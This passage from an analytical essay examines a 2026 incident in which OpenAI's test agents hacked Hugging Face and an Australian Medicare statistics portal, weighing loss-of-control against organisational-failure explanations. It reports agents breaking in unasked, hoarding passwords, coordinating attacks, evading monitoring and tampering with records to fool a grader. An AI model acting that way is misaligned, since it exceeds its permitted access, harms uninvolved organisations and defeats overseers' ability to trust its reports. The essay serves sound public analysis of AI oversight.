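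The behaviour also appeared outside hacking tests. On 19 June an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, and retrieved non-public data, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The agent had first tried and failed to get data from another Australian agency. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records. The incident is the best evidence for the safety researchers' reading, because nobody had asked the agent to hack anything.

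The outside investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. Agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues caught it making errors and adopting the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and could not rule out that it had misled them. Their counts of motives are therefore much less certain than their counts of messages, which are probably sound.

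### Evidence about the company

OpenAI gave the agents tasks that they could not do. No model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and ExploitGym had warned that some were impossible. These 198 tasks, 22 per cent of the total, made up 93 per cent of those that agents discussed on the message board. The technical report attributes the breach to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. OpenAI had trained the research model for both persistence and collaboration, so two of these three factors were partly its own doing. It could not have predicted the exact route the agents took, but after June it had good reason to expect some kind of escape.

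OpenAI also supervised its agents poorly. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the company admitted it had not monitored them in ways its own researchers thought important. OpenAI says the monitoring system it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. If so, the company could have prevented the breach without changing the model.

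The evidence on deadlines is thinner. OpenAI restarted the tests two days after it discovered that agents had taken over an internal service, which looks hasty, but its report doesn't explain the decision. California Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November, calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and blames a culture that put growth and rapid development before safety. No court has yet tested these allegations, and they resemble the explanation of Challenger that Vaughan rejected, in which bad priorities lead directly to a bad decision. If she is right about how organisations fail, replacing reckless managers with conscientious ones might not have helped unless somebody had the authority and the information to stop the test in June.

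The record on disclosure is clearer. OpenAI had noted the Medicare breach internally by 12 August but did not email the Australian agency concerned until 10 September. California says that OpenAI had made 27 incidents public by November, although it had told state investigators that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Those 80 cases were not necessarily successful attacks. The Australian government was slow too. Its staff found the email about a day and a half after it arrived, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email.

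Some facts fit both the loss-of-control and the organisational-failure readings. If training rewards an agent for getting around an obstacle, the agent learns the wrong lesson from the company's own training. The test also fits both readings, because OpenAI had to remove safeguards to measure what the models could do, which made reliable containment essential.

### Who investigated what

The outside investigation covers the agents in much more depth than the company, partly because of its terms. OpenAI agreed to seven questions. Six resembled ones METR had already proposed, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the design of the test had contributed. The effectiveness of the safeguards, the company's response and the origins of the behaviour in training were out of scope. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, took no payment, and let the company redact non-public information,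 though they say they noted any redactions important to their conclusions.

According to The Decoder, METR wants later investigations to be broader, with independent researchers examining which training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work, which could take weeks or months. Even these investigations would leave out much of what interested Vaughan. OpenAI has no equivalent of the records that let her reconstruct the decisions at NASA, where a presidential commission collected documents and interviewed the people involved, and the records went to the National Archives.

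Fifteen states also demanded answers from OpenAI in August, and TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley sent Sam Altman 16 questions. None of these inquiries seems to have published findings by the start of December 2026. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says OpenAI had "released" the model, which it had not. The mistake matters because rules that apply only when a company releases a model would not have covered this one. California's lawsuit may produce the best evidence, if the court makes OpenAI hand over its internal messages.

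### Agents at other companies

Anthropic and Meta have also said that their systems gained access to places without authorisation. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that three Anthropic models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests that went back to April. OpenAI's spokesperson told NPR that California had singled out his company for a problem that every major laboratory has.

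He has a point about the cause. If similar incidents happen at companies with different managers and reputations, one company's culture can't be the whole explanation. But the companies also share habits, such as testing models with their safeguards off, and they compete with one another. Perrow would expect repeated accidents across an industry, and he would not have thought they excused the companies.

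### Was loss of control speculation?

Since the Hugging Face breach, critics can no longer say, as they could before 2026, that nobody has seen an AI system escape its makers' control and do damage. Hundreds of agents worked together for days against a company that had nothing to do with their task, and the developer found out a week later. The agents also collected passwords and access they had no immediate use for, roughly as the theory of instrumental convergence predicts, so critics who called such behaviour imaginary were wrong.

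The breach has changed the argument about extinction much less. The agents were trying to pass a test, and the investigators found no sign of a larger plan. When Hugging Face revoked their passwords, some waited for the service to come back. Agents did tamper with their own records, but mostly to fool an automatic grader they imagined, and rarely to hide from people. Once OpenAI's staff understood what was happening, they shut the agents down.

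A reader might use the breach to revise Joe Carlsmith's six-step estimate of AI risk. OpenAI's agents misbehaved in ordinary tasks as well as tests, so she might double his 40 per cent probability that safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones, which would raise his total from about 5 per cent to about 10. People stopped these agents, so she might also halve the probability that the damage grows until humanity loses power, which would return the total to about 5. The breach is evidence about both steps, but she has to judge how much weight to give it.

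Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, still puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI close to zero, according to Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026). The attack on his company doesn't refute him, but he has a commercial interest in people not fearing open models.

Bonta's complaint also dismisses "science fiction fantasies" about rogue AI, a phrase that a trade group used in 2024 to oppose SB 1047. Bonta used it to argue that the company was responsible, which shows that someone can doubt stories about rogue machines and still want strict rules.

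### Is technical alignment the main remedy?

OpenAI's plan after the breach covered containment, monitoring, alignment and incident response. Of these, only alignment changes what the models are inclined to do. Any of several ordinary decisions, such as ending the test on 27 June or removing the impossible tasks, would probably have prevented the attack.

OpenAI also found that its agents' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran them with the instructions and software that surround its public products. A hundredfold reduction would still leave about seven of the 700 attackers. Seven might be enough for a breach, since a single agent found the first working passwords and passed them on to the rest. But with fewer messages to read, those seven might never have started attacking.

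Organisational remedies can fail too. Under OpenAI's August plan, staff were expected to pause an activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false. On 20 September another agent got out during a training run. According to California's complaint, OpenAI detected it within minutes, but the run continued for two hours before anybody intervened. This is consistent with Perrow's argument, since the new monitors and alarms are also parts that can fail. NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003 after its staff had grown used to foam striking the craft.

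How much alignment matters depends on where the agents are working. In a test, which a company can isolate, good containment and someone with the authority to stop it may be enough. A company can't isolate an agent that customers use on the internet, so it has to rely more on the agent's own restraint. Safety researchers who study only the model leave out the people who decide whether to stop it, which is a gap by their own standards. Organisational critics who treat the breach as ordinary corporate carelessness also leave something out, because carelessness doesn't explain why an agent asked about medical spending broke into a government website.

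A better model or a better-run laboratory would make such accidents rarer, but there would still be a complaint about legitimacy, because Hugging Face and the Australian government never agreed to bear the risk of OpenAI's tests. California has made a version of this complaint in court, calling the company's conduct a public nuisance and seeking, among other things, an order that would stop OpenAI from continuing it.
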